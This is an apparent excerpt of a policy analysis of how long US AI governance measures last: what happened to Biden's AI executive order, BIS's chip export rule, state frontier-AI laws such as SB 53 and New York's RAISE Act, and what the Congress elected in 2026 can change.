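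In *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017), Sharece Thrower studied executive orders from 1937 to 2013. She expected presidents to revoke the orders of predecessors whose politics differed from their own, and orders signed under divided government to last longer because the president would have had to moderate them. Her results broadly supported both predictions. But the evidence is weaker than the number of orders suggests, because almost a quarter of the revocations in her data happened at once in 1986, when Reagan revoked more than 360 obsolete orders. Her main effects shrink when these are excluded.

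Later presidents have formally revoked only about a quarter of the executive orders signed since 1937, although many of the rest no longer have any effect. When Trump took office in 2017, he revoked 11 of Obama's 276 orders. On his first day back in 2025, he revoked 78 of Biden's orders and other presidential actions, so the older record may understate the risk that orders now face. By Thrower's argument, Biden's AI order should have been more likely to last because he signed it while Republicans controlled the House, but Trump revoked it on his first day back.

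It would also be useful to know whether orders last longer when agencies help write them. In Notice & Comment, Thrower named the link between how an order is drafted and how long it lasts as a subject for future research.

### What became of Biden's AI order

Biden gave agencies well over a hundred tasks in Executive Order 14110. The table tracks the parts most relevant to frontier AI and to the government's capacity.

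| Part of the order | By January 2025 | After January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on large training runs and computing clusters | Commerce had required them since early 2024 | The duty ended |
| BIS rule to make the reports regular | Proposed in September 2024 | Never finished |
| Memorandum on agencies' use of AI | In force since March 2024 | Replaced in April 2025, with many duties kept |
| Memorandum on buying AI | In force since autumn 2024 | Replaced in April 2025 |
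| Chief AI officers | Appointed across the large agencies | Kept, with more emphasis on adopting AI |
| Computing for academic researchers | Pilot running since January 2024 | Continued and expanded |
| Testing institute | Testing models under voluntary agreements | Renamed, and still testing |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Framework published in April 2024 | Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025 |

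The memoranda are more instructive than the testing institute because they rested partly on the order, while the institute never depended on its text. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to test any AI that could affect people's safety or rights, and to stop using it if they could not meet minimum standards. Trump's officials rewrote the rules in April 2025. They merged the two categories into "high-impact AI", gave agencies another year to comply, and put more weight on using AI quickly. But agencies still had to test high-impact systems before using them, monitor them for problems afterwards, and let people appeal against decisions where appropriate.

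The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to advise agencies on AI, and a 2022 law required agencies to keep listing their uses of AI. These duties did not depend on Biden's order, so Trump could change what OMB's guidance contained but could not withdraw it without replacing it.

The computing programme also originated in legislation, as it grew out of the task force that Congress created in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started the pilot in 2024, and Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended building on it. The NSF then announced a permanent operations centre, according to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee background paper for a hearing. A bill to establish the resource formally was still pending at that point. It also helped that universities and start-ups used the programme and would have lost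 out if it closed, and that technology companies had contributed equipment and computing time.

The same law directed NIST to write its voluntary guide to managing AI risks, but did not require the guide to cover misinformation, climate change or diversity. The guide survived too, though the Action Plan recommended removing its references to those subjects.

The reporting duty also rested on a statute, the Defense Production Act, but section 705 of that act only allows the government to demand information, whereas the laws of 2020 and 2022 require officials to act. A new president can therefore stop using the power, and no court would order him to resume. A later president can use it again as long as Congress keeps renewing the act, most of which expires every few years.

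Politics explains the results about as well as law does. The parts that survived put little burden on private companies and suited Trump's aim of spreading AI through government and research. The reporting duty burdened developers and did not serve that aim. One order with eight parts offers too few cases to show how much the statutes contributed, since most of the surviving parts had both a statute and a sympathetic president behind them.

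### An export rule that lasted four months

The fate of another BIS rule suggests the reporting rule might not have lasted much longer even if BIS had finished it before Biden left office.

On 13 January 2025, a week before the inauguration, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a worldwide system of controls on AI chips. Eighteen close allies could buy the chips almost freely. Most other countries faced limits on the total computing power they could import, and China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely barred from buying them. BIS also required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rules.

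Nvidia and several governments whose countries faced the limits objected strongly. On 13 May, 120 days after announcing the rule and two days before its main deadline, BIS said it would rescind it and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. The formal repeal was to follow in a later notice.

BIS could drop the rule that fast under Trump because export controls are exempt from notice and comment. The same exemption had let Biden's officials issue the rule in their last week in office. The Defense Production Act has a similar exemption, which would also have made a finished reporting rule easier to repeal than an ordinary regulation.

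The chip rule's second weakness was that it came far too late. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel a recent rule by simple majorities in both chambers, with the president's signature, and the agency may not then issue a substantially similar one. Each new Congress can review rules from roughly the last several months of the previous one. Republicans used the law to cancel more than a dozen of Obama's rules in 2017. An administration that wants a rule to last therefore has to finish it well before the election.

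The chip rule also had few defenders. No company had yet built a business that depended on it, while Nvidia and its foreign customers could see what it would cost them. By Patashnik's test, a rule is easy to undo if it hasn't changed anyone's investments before the next president takes office.

### State laws

A president cannot revoke a state law. Trump has sued states and threatened to withhold their federal funds, but by December 2026 California's and New York's laws on frontier developers were still standing. Either legislature can repeal its state's law, normally with the governor's signature, but neither seems likely to do so soon.

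| State law | Subject | In force from | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers' risk plans and incident reports | January 2026 | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same, with incident reports due within 72 hours | January 2027 | State attorney general |
| Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act | Face scans, fingerprints and similar data | 2008 | Anyone whose data a company mishandles |

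New York's law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee frontier developers and report on them each year. The office may help the law last, because its staff will have a continuing job and its reports will remind legislators of the law. California instead gave new duties to existing officials. Its law will go through its first change of governor in January, when Gavin Newsom, who could not run again in 2026, leaves office.

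Both laws are too new to show much about durability. Illinois has a much longer record, though its privacy law covers data collection rather than model safety. A company must get written consent before it scans someone's face or fingerprint, and the person can sue for at least $1,000 if it does not. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that every scan counts as a separate violation, which the restaurant chain White Castle estimated could cost it more than $17 billion in damages. The next year legislators limited each person to one payment but kept the consent requirement. By then the law had a constituency of residents and the lawyers who represent them. Illinois has since added a law against AI discrimination in employment, which took effect in January 2026.

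SB 53 creates no such constituency, because only the attorney general can sue. Its best protection against repeal may be that large developers have already written the safety plans it requires. They need similar documents for New York and the European Union, so repealing the California law would save them little.

Colorado's experience shows the risk of a long delay between passing a law and enforcing it. Its legislature passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024, to take effect in February 2026. Legislators then postponed it to the end of June, and in May 2026 they replaced it with a milder law. Because the original never took effect, companies that disliked it had two years to lobby before anyone had benefited from it.

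A single federal statute could also override California's and New York's laws at once, so they are less independent of each other than they look. The November elections made that less likely, at least without a federal standard to replace the state laws.

### What the new Congress can change from January 2027

*What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and about 255 of the 435 House seats. The midterms changed control of Congress but not the presidency, so Trump's orders on frontier AI stay in force until he or a later president revokes them. His term runs until January 2029.

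The immediate change is in oversight. Committee chairs can set hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's agreement, and Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, expects them to call technology executives. The chairs could also demand the unpublished framework for testing models, or the evidence behind the June export-control letter to Anthropic. The administration could refuse, citing secrecy or the president's right to confidential advice, and a court fight might outlast the Congress. Omer Tene, a lawyer Bracy quotes, expects "intense scrutiny" of the FTC, including of cases it decides not to bring.

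Franzen (2026) notes in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats can also block nominees. These include FTC commissioners and the heads of BIS and NIST, but not the director of CAISI, who needs no Senate vote. But Trump can often run an agency through acting officials, and blocking an FTC nominee would leave the FTC with even fewer members.

Spending bills give Democrats more influence. Congress must pass 12 of them each year to fund the government, and NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) notes that the parties will have to cooperate on them. Democrats could ask for more money for CAISI on the condition that it publish its evaluations. Such conditions normally expire with the fiscal year, but they can last for decades if Congress keeps renewing them. It has renewed the Hyde Amendment, which bars federal money for most abortions, every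 year since 1976.

Even funding that Congress has approved is less secure than it used to be. In 2025 Trump withheld about $4 billion in foreign aid until the money was due to expire, and the Supreme Court let him keep it frozen while the case continued. An administration that did not want CAISI to expand might try to withhold its funding in the same way.

A new statute faces the most obstacles. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need about six Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 35 House Republicans and up to 13 Republican senators. Trump has said he will "become Mr. Veto", adding that "at some point we'll probably make deals".

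The Democrats also disagree among themselves. According to Bracy, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to curb the development of superintelligence and pause new data centres, while Representative Scott Peters, a moderate, has called the discussion so far "pretty devoid of fact". A narrow bill on audits or incident reports could probably unite them more easily than a moratorium.

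Shakeel Hashim of Transformer predicted that Congress would pass a law on frontier models in the first months of 2027 and that Trump might sign it, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer is more cautious. He recalls that after the 2016 election Congress debated social media for years without passing any meaningful regulation, and left the subject mostly to judges and juries. The prospects for AI legislation are better in one respect, because six leading companies have already accepted in the White House Accord that it may make sense to turn their promises into law.

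### Are statutes really more durable?

On average, policies set by statute last longer than those set by executive order. Lewis's estimates are the best evidence for this, and they fit the rules for undoing each, since repealing a statute takes a majority in both chambers and usually the president's agreement, whereas a president can revoke an order alone. But Congress may also be more likely to legislate for policies that already have wide support, which would help them last in any form. Lewis controlled for an agency's function and the politics at its creation, but he had no direct measure of its support.

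Some statutes lose important parts soon after they pass. Scheffler (2024) calls these lost parts "ghosts" in the case of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health insurance law. Congress repealed the law's long-term care insurance programme before it paid any benefits, and its tax on expensive health plans before anyone paid it. Congress also cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero. Scheffler attributes such losses partly to trade-offs between getting the law passed and making it hard to undo. For example, postponing a tax can win votes for a bill but gives opponents years to remove the tax before anyone benefits from the revenue. The sponsors of a federal AI law will face the same temptation, as Colorado's legislators did.

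Some executive actions have lasted for decades. In 1981 Reagan ordered agencies to send their major draft rules to the White House for review. Clinton replaced the order in 1993 with a version that is still in force, and no president has given up the power, because each has found it useful. Biden also left Trump's AI orders of 2019 and 2020 in place, and Congress later wrote the second order's requirement to list AI uses into law. An order that gives presidents more control, or that both parties can accept, can outlast the president who signed it without a statute.

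Executive action can also build a constituency. In 2012 Obama's officials began to protect from deportation many people who had come to the country illegally as children. Hundreds of thousands of them took jobs or enrolled at universities. Trump tried to end the programme in 2017, but universities and states were among those who sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that his officials had not justified the decision properly. *Persistent Unilateral Action*, a mathematical model of such cases, shows how a president can help a group that is too weak to win in Congress. By acting first he strengthens the group, which then reduces opposition to its demands. Biden's reporting requirement did not strengthen any comparable group.

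Finally, some decisions last because nobody can reverse their results. Later presidents have been about nine percentage points less likely to revoke orders that immediately release, move or reassign government property or staff, probably because revoking them would achieve little. Export licences for AI chips can also have irreversible results. If Nvidia delivers chips to Chinese customers under the licences Commerce approved in 2026, a later president can refuse new licences but cannot get the chips back.
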